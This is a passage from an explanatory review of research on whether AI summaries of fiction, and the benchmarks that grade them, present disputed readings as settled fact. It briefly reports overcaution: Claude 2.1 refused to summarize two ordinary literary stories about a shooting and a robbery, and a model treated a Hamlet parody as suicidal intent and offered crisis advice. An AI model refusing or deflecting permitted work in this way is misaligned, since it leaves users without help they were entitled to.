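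GPT-4o did best in June 2024, with 55.8%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4%. No model with openly available weights beat chance. The closed models averaged 59.8% on pairs that a sentence or two could settle and 41.6% on pairs that required reasoning over the whole book. When new readers checked 152 of the claims, they gave the expected label to 97.4%. If their mistakes were independent, they would label both claims correctly in about 95% of pairs. That would be about 39 points above GPT-4o's score, but much better models have appeared since.

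Competent readers disagree about whether the ghosts at Bly are real or the governess imagines them. These two claims would therefore make a poor test pair, even though they concern the same events and cannot both be true. Karpinska and colleagues reviewed every pair and resolved any claim that seemed subjective or incorrect, either with the annotators or between themselves. This is right for a test of comprehension, since no model should lose points for a defensible opinion, but it means that a perfect score would not show how a model handles disputes. The model also has to answer true or false, so it could not report that the text leaves the question open even if it had worked that out.

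If researchers did put disputed claims into a test like this, yes-or-no labels could mark a reading as true because it is popular. For example, if seven of ten annotators learned at school that the ghosts are real and answer yes, a majority vote records the claim as true. A summary that says the ghosts are real then gets full credit, and one that says the governess is deluded gets none, although three of the ten annotators would defend it. A neutral summary that says the governess reports seeing ghosts also gets full credit, because everyone accepts that she does. Training a model on these scores therefore wouldn't favor neutral summaries over those that take the majority's side.

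### Letting models set and mark the test

Checking summaries of books by hand is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues paid about $40 per summary, and later teams looked for ways to cover more text with less human work. Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) built *CNNSum*, a benchmark of 695 samples from Chinese novels, each 16,000 to 128,000 tokens long, with annotation led by people. They concluded that summarizing such long texts mainly requires memory, so small models were better value than large ones. They also found that changing the type of prompt could greatly affect a model's performance. This is a reason to be cautious about any single score, perhaps especially for disputed texts, where a prompt may or may not ask for other readings.

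*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes HAMLET, an almost entirely automated framework that splits each of 16 recent novels into chunks of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o lists the key facts in each chunk at three levels, from the central theme through subtopics to small details. It then writes questions about them, some on the story's events and others on its deeper meaning. The model being tested receives the whole novel and answers each question with a short summary. GPT-4o checks which key facts the summary includes and whether its sentences are faithful to the chunk.

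Deng and colleagues tested eight models, six of them on all 814 questions. On questions about deeper meaning, the six recalled between 76% and 90% of the central themes but only 11% to 27% of the small details. Recall was lowest for details from the middle of a book. GPT-4o had the highest share of faithful sentences on those questions, at 64%. GPT-4o also served as the automatic judge. Three expert graduate students labeled samples of its judgments, and it matched their labels 98.1% of the time on recall and 91.6% on faithfulness. An older method, which checked summaries against the full text instead of chunks of it, managed only 52.9% on faithfulness.

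It would work badly for James. If GPT-4o checked an answer against the chunk that contains chapter V, it could reject the delusion reading without being given the evidence for it in chapter XX. Any claim about the ghosts would first have to pass a filter that Deng and colleagues call objectivity, which removes key facts that involve speculation or a value judgment. A strict filter would remove both "the ghosts are real" and "the governess imagines them", leaving no trace of the dispute in the benchmark, even among the questions about deeper meaning.

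*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closer to preserving two sides, though with shorter texts, including news, meetings and government reports. For each summary sentence, one copy of Llama 3.1, the Advocate, argued that it was faithful, and another, the Skeptic, argued that it might not be. A third copy reviewed the arguments and proposed a label. Three human annotators read the arguments and the proposed label before choosing their own. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was 0.58 for faithfulness and 0.79 for the simpler task of matching key facts. The Advocate and the Skeptic could have argued usefully about the ghosts, but their arguments were meant to help people settle on a label, and the benchmark scores only the label.

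Automatic scoring may also be least reliable for older fiction, the subject of many famous disputes over meaning. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) describes NOVELSUM, an evaluation of summaries of nineteenth-century Scandinavian novels. In that evaluation, automatic scoring was less reliable for factual accuracy and for criteria related to setting.

### Annotators forgive one bad sentence

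All of these methods rely on human judgment, either directly or as the standard for an automatic judge. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply the rule that benchmarks usually assume, that a summary is faithful only if every sentence is. Most benchmarks ask annotators for one label per summary, and an annotator may feel that two faithful sentences out of three are enough to call the summary faithful.

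The team studied four benchmarks of short summaries, averaging about two to eight sentences. They had no human labels for individual sentences, so they asked five open-weight models to judge each one and combined the judgments in two ways. Taking the lowest score applies the strict rule and gives 0 in the example, while taking the average gives 0.67. The average matched the human labels better than the strict rule for all five models on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. The differences were modest. For the strongest model on the largest benchmark, the correlation with human labels was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the strict rule.

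Model errors could produce the same pattern even if the people were strict, because when a model wrongly flags one sentence, the lowest score drops to zero while the average barely moves. Zhang and colleagues checked 492 sentences by hand and found that the models' error rates were too low to explain the result. In 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful, depending on the benchmark, all five models had flagged at least one sentence. A human reviewer examined 78 sentences that all five had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

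The summaries were short and their errors were plain, such as invented details, so this is only indirect evidence about disputed readings in long texts. It is still discouraging, because a summary can settle a dispute with a single word, such as the verb "imagines", and people who overlook an invented fact in a three-sentence summary will probably overlook that too. Labeling each claim separately, as Kim and colleagues did, makes errors harder to miss, but averaging the labels can hide them again, because one bad claim among 20 has little effect on the average.

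### Marking the argument instead of the answer

None of these benchmarks scores a long summary against several expert readings. The closest is a September 2026 proposal by Hershcovich and colleagues, a computer scientist and two literary scholars. It has no results yet, and it is more about literary interpretation in general than about summaries.

Their central idea is that agreeing with an interpretation is different from judging it well supported. A critic can reject a reading and still admit that it accounts for the text. They would therefore start with questions literary scholars actually ask, such as why a passage is ironic, and collect several scholars' answers as references, while allowing for good answers the references don't include.

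Their example comes from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". Old Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". The comparison can be connected to her failing health and approaching death, or it can be read as gently comic, because she seems ready to inspect heaven as practically as she inspects the city. A benchmark could require a model to explain what supports each reading and how each can account for the evidence for the other. A scholar might also challenge part of the answer to see whether the model revises it for a good reason or only because it was challenged.

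Scholars would judge each answer on three things separately. They would check for plain errors, such as invented quotations. They would assess how well the answer connects its evidence to its interpretation and how it treats the alternatives. They would also say how plausible they find the interpretation. The benchmark would keep every scholar's judgments and reasons instead of reducing them to a majority vote. When readings exclude each other, as when the ghosts are either real or imaginary, each scholar could split the probability between them. The two readings of Madam Bæk can both be right, so they would get separate grades.

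Under such a scheme, a summary that declared the governess deluded could get good marks for accuracy and poor marks for its treatment of alternatives. Markers would no longer have to judge whether "the governess imagines the ghosts" is true or false. The scheme would be expensive because each book needs several experts who know it well. It also depends on scholars fairly marking arguments they reject, and an apparitionist such as Oliver Evans might have marked Edmund Wilson too harshly. Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that whether scholars can do this still needs testing.

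## How can evaluators tell that a summary has settled an open question?

Literary scholars would notice if a summary settled an open question, but they are expensive to hire. A cheaper method is to have a language model edit each claim in the summary until nobody could reasonably dispute it, then measure how much the claim changed. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this the Ambiguity Rewrite Metric in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*

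The paper's title refers to the end of the film *Inception*. The main character, who may be dreaming, spins a top that will fall only if he is awake, and the film ends before the audience sees whether it falls. A summary that says he returns to reality settles the question. A careful rewrite would say that the top is wobbling when the film ends.

The metric probably comes closer than any benchmark for long summaries to detecting silent settlement, but most of what it detects is something else.

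### From "aliens" to "strange figures"

The model receives a story, a summary and one sentence from the summary, which counts as one claim. If the sentence is fine, the model repeats it. Otherwise it makes the smallest edit that fixes the problem, and it can also explain the edit. This produces three signals:

1. Whether the sentence changed. A changed sentence counts as subjective, which means that reasonable readers could disagree about whether the story supports it.
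2. The edit distance, which is the smallest number of words that someone would have to add, delete or replace to get from the original to the rewrite.
3. The number of separate reasons in the explanation.

One of the stories describes an abduction by "strange figure(s)", and a model's summary calls them aliens. Many readers think that is a fair assumption and would label the claim faithful. Others point out that the author never identifies the figures. The rewrite uses the story's wording, which avoids having to choose between the two views.

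Suppose the original sentence was "Aliens abduct a man" and the rewrite was "Strange figures abduct a man." The sentence has changed, so it counts as subjective. The edit distance is two, because one word replaces "aliens" and another is added. The one reason for the change is that the author never calls the figures aliens.

Edit distance is a poor guide to how much a claim matters. Changing "The governess imagines two ghosts" to "The governess reports two ghosts" gives a distance of one word, while adding "because the headmaster will not keep him" to "Miles does not go back to school" gives a distance of seven. An evaluator who ranked claims by edit distance would put a missing detail about Miles's schooling far above the main dispute over *The Turn of the Screw*.

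### Readers can agree and still be wrong

The stories come from an earlier dataset, *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), which contains 32 stories from two Reddit forums where amateurs post fiction. Three models summarized each story, producing 96 summaries with 568 sentences. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Claude 3, all now old. The stories average fewer than 800 words, so the results are direct evidence about summaries of short texts, not long ones.

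Three hired readers labeled every sentence in 96 summaries as faithful or unfaithful and found errors in 35 of the summaries. Their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, high enough that most researchers would have accepted the labels. Three members of the research team also checked the summaries, as did another group of readers who had a list of possible errors generated by GPT-4. After combining the results and discarding false alarms, the team found errors in 60 summaries.

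In a story about Valentine's Day, the narrator says of his date, "Her heart was mine." The sentence could be romantic or literal when it first appears, but at the end he cuts out her heart and eats it, which shows that he meant it literally. A summary of the story described him as dreaming of finding love, and the original readers missed the error. Evaluators have to distinguish an ambiguity like this, which the author resolves, from one that the author leaves open.

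GPT-4's suggestions helped readers find errors but also misled them. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father, and the narrator suffers for it. GPT-4 suggested that a summary was wrong to call the narrator a victim of the curse, and the readers accepted this, although the narrator plainly was one. Using a model to find disputable claims can therefore lead people to dispute accurate ones.

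### Does rewriting make claims easier to judge?

For the 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the StorySumm sentences it had labeled subjective. Three hired readers judged whether each sampled claim, shown in either its original or its rewritten form, was faithful to the story. They then saw the other version and chose the better one.

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| All three readers gave the same label | 36% | 57% |
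| At least two readers called it faithful | 20% | 89% |
| Readers preferred it | 23% | 77% |

The 36% applies only to claims that Claude selected for rewriting, so it is not the rate of agreement on model summaries in general. The sample behind these percentages may also be as small as 91 claims.

Rewriting clearly improved the claims, but the reason is less certain. Most readers rejected about four in five of the originals, which suggests that many contained ordinary errors. For example, in one StorySumm summary a character gets 15 silver coins for a gold coin, but in the story he gets three. Correcting that number would increase agreement among readers without reopening any question of interpretation. The study doesn't separate this kind of improvement from the one in the "aliens" example.

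Readers also rated the reasons Claude gave for the rewrites they preferred. On average, a majority of readers considered 69% of the reasons in an explanation important to their choice. In 99% of explanations, no reason struck a majority as wrong. As a check, the team included a few nonsensical reasons, which readers rejected five times out of six.

### Too many rewrites

Subbiah and colleagues also tested whether the metric could find subjective claims. Two of the authors labeled every sentence in StorySumm as subjective or objective. The team then compared the metric with simpler ways of prompting the same models, including asking directly whether a claim was objective, asking this after showing the model examples, and having the model reason three separate times about whether the claim was faithful.

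The team measured performance with balanced accuracy and F1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of subjective claims that a method flags and the share of objective claims that it leaves unflagged, so guessing scores about 50 out of 100. F1 also takes into account how many of the flagged claims are really subjective. The team calculated F1 separately for subjective and objective claims and averaged the two, with 1 as a perfect score.

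| Method | Claude 3.5, balanced accuracy | Claude 3.5, F1 | GPT-4, balanced accuracy | GPT-4, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 63.9 | 0.61 | 58.0 | 0.57 |
| Question with examples | 66.2 | 0.62 | 58.9 | 0.56 |
| Three reasoned answers | 50.4 | 0.50 | 57.7 | 0.59 |
| Rewriting | 69.2 | 0.53 | 63.6 | 0.58 |

Rewriting had the best balanced accuracy with both models, but it didn't have the best F1 with either. With Claude, its F1 was well below that of a direct question.

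This is probably because Claude rewrote too much, changing 341 of the 568 sentences. Judging from the scores, the authors labeled only about a fifth of the sentences subjective, so roughly seven in ten of Claude's rewrites changed a sentence the authors considered objective. Some of these rewrites would have corrected plain errors, as the prompt also asked.

This may be acceptable for an editor who wants a list of sentences to check. But a researcher who used the number of rewrites to estimate how often models settle open questions would get a figure that is much too high. The number also depends on the model and the prompt. When asked to fix only subjective wording, GPT-4 rewrote 486 sentences, and its balanced accuracy fell to 54. A model from 2026 would probably be more selective, but a researcher would still have to check a sample of its rewrites by hand.

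### Four ways to write a disputable claim

The two authors who labeled the sentences also sorted the subjective ones into four types. The examples below of the first three types come from a short story in the team's prompts. In the story, a girl called Shelly rescues an injured squirrel from her dog and gets advice from a vet.

| Type | What the summarizer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Uses a phrase that only partly matches the story's meaning | The dog almost eats the squirrel, and the summary says its "prey drive is activated" |
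| Detail | Adds a small, plausible detail | The squirrel becomes "fluffy" |
| Causation | Leaves out an important part of how something happened | Shelly "figures out" how to nurse the squirrel, with no mention of the vet |
| Explicit | States something that the author left open or only implied | The strange figures become aliens |

Only the "explicit" type is silent settlement. Even this type is a little too broad, because an author can imply something so strongly that no competent reader would dispute it. The summarizer creates the other three types of problem. For example, any dispute about whether Shelly's squirrel is fluffy doesn't come from something the author left open.

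To test whether these types of ambiguity cause disagreement, the team had Claude 3.5 write versions of StorySumm claims with the ambiguities added or removed. All three readers agreed on 27% of the claims written to be subjective and 56% of those written to be objective, a statistically significant difference. But 56% is low for claims that are supposed to be clear, and the team attributes many of the remaining disagreements to readers' mistakes. Disagreement is therefore an unreliable sign that a particular claim is open to interpretation.

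The "explicit" type was the rarest of the four, and "wording" was the most common. These results don't establish that models seldom settle open questions, because of how the team selected stories and claims. When they built StorySumm, they removed any story that was too ambiguous for them to agree on, which might well have ruled out a story like Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*. In the later study, they also left out a few claims about stories whose intent was too confusing to determine. Both studies treated general commentary on a story's themes separately, although a summarizer can easily adopt a contested reading in such commentary.

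Subbiah and colleagues suggest that explicit interpretation may be acceptable when a summary is meant to interpret a story as well as recount it. That seems right as long as readers can tell which sentences are interpretation. Readers can't tell from "Aliens abduct a man" that the aliens are an interpretation, but they can from "strange figures, perhaps aliens, abduct a man."

### Are people any better?

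Three computer science students each summarized five StorySumm stories without help from a language model. The 15 summaries contained 108 claims, and three hired readers judged whether each claim was faithful to its story. The readers all agreed on 76% of the students' claims and 73% of the claims in summaries written by language models, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This is reasonable evidence that human summaries contain disputable claims too. Anyone who condenses a story has to paraphrase it, and readers will sometimes disagree about whether the paraphrase is fair.

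This result is much weaker evidence that people and models are equally good at leaving questions open. The students' figure is based on only 108 claims, so it could easily be about eight points too high or too low by chance, and probably more, because claims from the same summary are not independent. The writers were also computer science students summarizing very short stories. A critic who has spent years on Henry James might do much better, or might do worse because of a strong attachment to one reading.

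A more basic limitation is that the study measured disagreement but did not record which reading each writer chose. Three writers who believe the ghosts are real would all call "Two ghosts come to Bly" faithful, so the study would count the claim as agreed.

The same limitation could hide a difference between people and models. Suppose ten people and ten models summarize James's novella. Five of the people treat the ghosts as real and five treat them as imaginary, while all ten models treat them as real. Readers might disagree just as often about the models' summaries as about the people's, but someone who relied on the models would never come across the reading that the ghosts are imaginary.

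StorySumm contains a small example of models making the same choice. In one story, the narrator speaks to a dead mother, who answers with abuse. The narrator smiles and says that at least the mother can no longer hurt anyone. Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2 all summarized the encounter as affectionate or comforting. Subbiah and colleagues count this as an error rather than a defensible reading, so the example doesn't show models silently settling an open question. It does show that different models can misread a story in the same way, which agreement rates among human readers would not reveal.

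### Making models argue both sides

Another way to find disputable claims is to have several copies of a model argue about them, as Min and colleagues did with their Advocate and Skeptic. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) gave four copies of Llama 3 a source and a summary. They told two copies to start out believing that the summary was faithful and the other two that it was not. The copies debated for up to three rounds and could change their positions. If they still disagreed, other copies read the arguments and voted.

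Most of the improvement came from assigning the opinions. On summaries of meetings, a single copy's labels had a balanced accuracy of 68.2, compared with 69.1 for a debate without assigned opinions and 75.1 for a debate with them. The assigned opinions helped the copies find errors they would otherwise have missed, but also led them to raise more false alarms.

Koupaee and colleagues call a summary ambiguous if it has correct interpretations that lead to opposite judgments of its faithfulness. One example is a news summary that quotes Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The phrase has two readings, only one of which the source supports. It could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that Merkel was responding to his comments on climate change and, separately, to Brexit.

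Linguists looked for such problems in 770 sentences from summaries of meetings and found them in 131, or 17%. They chose from 16 types, most of them in three groups:

- Implicit reasoning, in which the summarizer draws a conclusion that the source never states.
- Meaning, which includes vague words, loose paraphrases and sentences with two possible structures.
- Context, which includes merging separate topics and presenting a hypothetical case as fact.

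This list is more detailed than the four types for stories, and it largely overlaps with "wording", "detail" and "causation". But none of its 16 types covers a summary that settles a question the source deliberately leaves open. Such a type may not be needed very often for meetings, but it would be the most important one on the list for a novel.

The team then tested several ways of detecting the ambiguous sentences automatically, again with Llama 3.

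| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask 41 times whether the sentence is faithful, and look for a nearly even split | 52.0 |
| Give the model the list of types | 59.3 |
| Look for debates in which no copy changed its mind | 66.1 |
| Give the model the list and the arguments from the debate | 71.4 |

Asking a model the same question 41 times was hardly better than guessing as a way to tell whether the question was open. A model can give the same answer every time even when people could defend the opposite one, so consistency is poor evidence that a question is closed. Reading arguments for both sides worked much better, but not well enough to rely on without human checks.

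Debate might also work for James's novella, although nobody has tested it on a text like that. "Two ghosts come to Bly" isn't ambiguous by Koupaee and colleagues' definition, because the sentence has only one meaning, but the novella leaves open whether it is true. Copies of a model prompted to defend or attack the sentence could still each draw on one camp's evidence, and a model given both arguments might then report that each side had a good case.

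It would also need some standard for what counts as a good case. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) labels a summary sentence ambiguous because of a pronoun. In the source, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which the summary changes to "Syrian airspace". Annotators for an earlier benchmark had all rejected the sentence, and most readers would probably agree with them, since "its" most naturally refers to Turkey. Koupaee and colleagues told their linguists to ignore extremely implausible interpretations of this kind. For a famous book, evaluators could ask instead whether any competent critic has defended the reading.

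Koupaee and colleagues want to detect ambiguous sentences so that evaluators can remove them before scoring a summary. When they removed the sentences that their linguists had marked, the models' labels agreed better with the human ones. With a contested text, though, this would remove the sentences that matter most, as HAMLET's objectivity filter would. An evaluator checking whether a summary presents an open question as settled should keep these sentences and check whether the rest of the summary mentions the dispute.

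Neither rewriting nor debate would reliably catch a summary that settles a question by omission. If a summarizer leaves out Mrs. Grose's protest at the lake, the summary has no sentence about it for a model to rewrite or debate. To notice the omission, an evaluator needs a list of the passages each side relies on, and for most books someone would have to compile that list by hand.

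## Do summaries of fiction decide what the story leaves open?

Summaries sometimes decide what a story leaves open, but there is no good estimate of how often. The best direct evidence is a 2024 study in which writers judged summaries of their own stories. Most of the problems they found were errors, omissions and vague wording. Tests of newer models mostly measure related skills, such as answering questions about a passage.

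### Writers grade summaries of their own stories

For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 25 short stories from nine writers, eight of whom had a writing degree. None of the stories had appeared online, so the models had no criticism of them to repeat. The longest was just under 10,000 tokens. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarized the stories in December 2023 and January 2024, but Claude refused two, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery. The prompt asked for about 400 words, including "some analysis of the story", so the models were following instructions when they interpreted the stories.

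The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 on four questions:

- Does it cover the important plot points?
- Does it misrepresent details or make things up?
- Is it coherent, fluent and readable?
- Does it correctly analyze some of the main themes?

This is the percentage of summaries that got the top rating on each question.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56 | 39 | 12 |
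| Faithfulness | 44 | 30 | 8 |
| Coherence | 60 | 59 | 32 |
| Analysis | 56 | 43 | 20 |

Even GPT-4 wrote a fully faithful summary less than half the time. Many of its mistakes were probably small, since its average faithfulness rating was 3.1 out of 4.

To get the top rating for analysis, a summary had to touch on themes, feelings or interpretations that the writer had hoped to communicate. This is close to Hirsch's standard, and it makes silent settlement hard to detect. If a story leaves a question open on the page and the summary answers it the way the writer would, the writer has no reason to complain. Each story also had only one judge and no published criticism, so nobody can tell whether competent readers would have disagreed. (At least one writer was more relaxed than Hirsch, and praised a summary for analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done!")

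Seven of the writers also marked specific problems in 69 summaries. They marked 104 passages of analysis that the story didn't support, 104 factual errors and 64 passages that were too vague. Llama wrote 70 of the unsupported passages, GPT-4 wrote 18 and Claude 16. The factual errors were mostly about what characters did or felt.

### When a summary misses the subtext

Subtext is what a story conveys without stating it. In one story, a narrator at the summit of a mountain says, "The cold settled into me." The writer meant that the narrator dies there. In one summary, the narrator decides to stay at the summit, which is a plain error because the story describes no such decision. But "the narrator freezes to death" would also have been more definite than the story's words. The safest summary would have kept the line about the cold.

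In another story, the narrator says of a character called Arkady, "He looked nice", and "I felt warm in the cheeks". Claude didn't recognize this as attraction and named the wrong person as the narrator's love interest. Subbiah and colleagues think Claude assumed a conventional heterosexual, monogamous relationship instead of following the text. Another writer complained that a summary relied on a "hypernormative interpretive framework". These cases resemble silent settlement, since the summaries gave the more conventional reading and no sign of another. However, the study counts the Arkady reading as an error because the writer considered the attraction clear.

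Some summaries resolved a story's ambiguity by omission. One writer's story ended in contemplation, but the summary described contentment and left out any hesitancy. Another writer said that in a Claude summary, everything in the "text" was accurate but the "subtext" was wrong or missing. A checker looking only for false statements could easily pass such a summary.

The study's closest example of a summary settling an open question without saying so involves an unreliable narrator, one whose account readers have reason to doubt. He calls himself practical and says he wants a "small, normal life". Then he meets a girl and says, "I think she's just like me. She loves traveling". GPT-4 wrote that the two share a desire for a simple life. The story gives no evidence that she wants one, and some reason to doubt that he does. GPT-4 presented his opinion as fact, an error that resembles the "explicit"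 type of ambiguity in the StorySumm research. "He believes she is like him" would have been accurate without making the summary longer.

Ten of the 25 stories had unreliable narrators, and all three models got lower average ratings on those. The gap was 0.40 points for Claude and less than 0.2 for the other two, on the four-point scale. With so few stories, these gaps could be due to chance.

Automatic checking would have missed most of these problems. When Subbiah and colleagues ran the claim-checking method from FABLES with a model as the judge, it gave all three models an average of 0.99 out of 1, although the writers had found Llama much less faithful than GPT-4.

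### Do newer models do better?

Newer models probably make fewer plain errors, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with them. *Attention Flows* (2026) collected 5,400 summaries of 150 novels from nine models and matched them to passages in the books. This data is more useful for studying what summaries emphasize than how they handle disputed readings.

The closest evidence on recent models comes from a test of a related skill, answering expert questions about language and literature. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote the questions and an ideal answer to each, and six of the contributors graded the models' answers as 0, 1 or 2. Scores are percentages of the maximum, mostly on 222 of the questions. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64.4% and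 GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%. The average was only 39.7%, but the models included several small ones and two not trained to follow instructions.

All the models did worse on literature than on logic. The graders also assessed each skill that a question tested, and the three leading models earned full credit for 73.3% of the skills in logic questions but only 52.5% in questions about texts.

In one question, someone says they have a ton of backstory to explain, and a friend replies, "Drop the lore man." The friend could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out". A model's answer had to explain both meanings to get full credit.

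DeepSeek R1 chose the second meaning and added that the friend was impatient. This is silent settlement, although it occurs in an answer rather than a summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose the first meaning and described the friend as receptive. It mentioned the other meaning of "drop" but dismissed it in this context. Foster and colleagues criticize both answers for committing to an intention that the exchange doesn't establish. The criticism is fair, but Gemini's answer is better because readers would at least learn that the word can be taken another way.

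Foster and colleagues describe a recurring error in which models gave a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the wording. Some of the questions were designed to elicit this error. One quotes Othello's "Excellent wretch!" speech and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. Othello is famous for jealousy, but he has no suspicions at this point in the play, and "wretch" was then a term of affection, so a model that accepted the question's premise would be plainly wrong. On the 20 questions with misleading premises or altered wording, the 17 models averaged 25.4%.

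The hardest question about literature was probably one that presented Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. All 17 models scored zero on it. GPT-5.6 Sol read the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice.

Omission was the most common problem in the literary answers. Foster and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade a second set of answers, to reworded versions of the questions. It gave the literary answers 83.7% for relevance but 27.6% for covering the points in an ideal expert answer.

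None of the benchmark's 27 question categories covers ambiguity, so its scores don't measure how often models chose one reading where there were two. The graders could also see which model had written each answer. Models might overlook second meanings more often when they summarize 300 pages than when they answer a question about the meaning of a single line, because only the question prompts them to consider what the line could mean.

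### Three kinds of unreliable narrator

A summarizer who doesn't notice that a narrator is unreliable will probably repeat the narrator's claims as fact. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice, using a dataset called TUNA. It has 817 short first-person texts, about 500 of them from fiction and the rest from blogs, Reddit posts and hotel reviews. The models labeled the texts but didn't summarize them, so this is another test of a related skill.

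Brei and colleagues count narrators as unreliable only if they mislead unintentionally, which excludes deliberate liars. They distinguish three kinds of unreliability, and a narrator can have more than one. People with degrees in English literature labeled every text for all three.

| Kind | What makes the narrator unreliable | Possible sign in *The Turn of the Screw* | Best model score | Most that guessing could earn |
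|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-narrational | Verbal habits such as hedging, digressing or admitting to a poor memory | The governess writes "my delusion" | 63.9 | 50 |
| Inter-narrational | Another character contradicts the narrator, or the narrator describes an unreliable past self and hasn't changed | Mrs. Grose sees nobody at the lake | 35.8 | 33 |
| Inter-textual | The narrator fits a stock type: an innocent, a madman, a rogue or a clown | The governess resembles the madman | 30.8 | 20 |

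These are F1 scores averaged over the possible labels, not simple accuracy. The last column matters because the number of labels ranges from two for the first kind to five for the third. The best score for noticing contradictions was less than three points above the most that guessing could score.

A summarizer of James probably most needs to detect contradictions. Mrs. Grose's protest, if a model detects it, is a good reason to write that the governess "says she sees" Miss Jessel. The third kind is less helpful because labeling the governess a madman would amount to accepting Edmund Wilson's theory. A model can therefore identify an unreliable narrator and still take a side.

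The results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Brei and colleagues tested only small or older models, such as Llama 3.3, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. The texts were also short, at most 1,050 tokens. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that a passage in a novel may support one interpretation until a later scene challenges it. In James's novella, the description of Quint and the scene at the lake are fifteen chapters apart, so no 1,050-token passage could contain both. A longer text gives a model more evidence, but the model may also overlook more of it.

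### What models do well

Models can do quite well at close reading, the interpretation of a passage from the details of its language. *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,331 multiple-choice questions based on 49 student essays from a university literature course. The questions cover, for example, what purpose a metaphor serves or how a passage's style relates to its historical context. The best model, Microsoft's fairly small Phi-4, answered 69.7% correctly. Three doctoral students in the humanities averaged 65.6% on part of the test, and guessing would score about 25%.

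Sui and colleagues still conclude that people do better, because the best student on each type of question equaled or beat the best model on 10 of the 11 types. But this comparison favors the students, because they answered few questions of some types and their scores varied widely. On questions about ranking stylistic features by importance, one student scored 75% and the other two scored zero.

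The multiple-choice format limits what the test shows about open questions. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that literary works have no objectively correct interpretation, only more and less reasonable ones, so they had the course instructor check that each correct answer could have three less reasonable alternatives. Like NoCha's pairs of claims, the questions are fair but exclude cases where two readings are equally good. A model with a high score might therefore still miss a second reading.

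In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) tested whether models could find the evidence for a critic's argument. They gave each model a whole novel and a passage of published criticism with a quotation from the novel removed, and asked it to supply the missing quotation. The 292 passages covered seven novels.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 64.7% of the quotations. On a smaller set of 40, it found 25, while a human expert found 22. The expert, one of the authors, had a degree in English and had read the books. The expert took about 12 minutes per quotation and Gemini about 45 seconds. A difference of three quotations is too small to show that Gemini is better, but it was at least competitive with the expert. The best open-weight model found only 29.1% of the full set.

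Some of the misses were reasonable. In *Frankenstein*, Elizabeth testifies for Justine, a servant accused of murder. A critic argues that the jury's response resembles Victor Frankenstein's self-absorption. Gemini and the expert both chose the sentence about the public's reaction to Elizabeth's testimony, but the critic had quoted Victor's remark about his gloomy imagination. The benchmark counts their answer as wrong, although it supports much of the argument.

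Other errors suggest that the models have a weaker sense of style. In a passage about *The Scarlet Letter*, a critic calls Roger Chillingworth a figure from melodrama. The expert chose a description of "a writhing horror" twisting across his face. Gemini, o3 and GPT-4.1 chose a much calmer description that mentions his uneven shoulders.

Neither study tested summaries or measured whether models settle open questions without saying so, but the retrieval results are encouraging. If a model read one paragraph by Wilson and another by Oliver Evans, it could probably find much of the evidence for both readings. Models may leave out one side's evidence because nothing prompted them to look for a second reading.

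### Case study: Patrick White's *The Solid Mandala*

In *How ChatGPT’s Semantic Parrotting (Compared to Gemini’s) Impacts Text Summarization*, Delmonte, Marchesini and Busetto (2025) examined how ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 summarized four excerpts from *The Solid Mandala*, Patrick White's novel about twin brothers in a suburb of Sydney. They listed 12 kinds of mistake that ChatGPT made, some in its summaries and others in its answers about White's style. Gemini avoided eight of them. The researchers studied only one novel and judged the summaries themselves, so the results can't support a general error rate.

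Some summaries contained plain errors. A strange man visits the brothers' house, and Waldo realizes that he is Johnny Haynes, a boy he once hated. ChatGPT's summary treated the stranger and Haynes as two people, both of whom kick at the house. Gemini correctly identified them as the same man.

Others were omissions. Delmonte and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to drop the narrator's comments and keep the events, unsurprisingly, since they had asked for "all that happens in the story". When they resubmitted half of one excerpt, the new summary included much that the first had left out, such as Waldo's envy of Arthur. Each excerpt was only a few thousand words long, so a summary of the whole novel would presumably omit far more.

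One mistake comes close to silently deciding something the story leaves open. White writes that the twins' mother kept "what he liked to think of as a sense of moral proportion", where "he" is Waldo. The wording hints that Waldo may be flattering her, and himself, since he believes he inherited this sense. In ChatGPT's summary, Waldo "thinks about how his mother had a sense of moral proportion", which removes the hint and presents her good judgment as fact.

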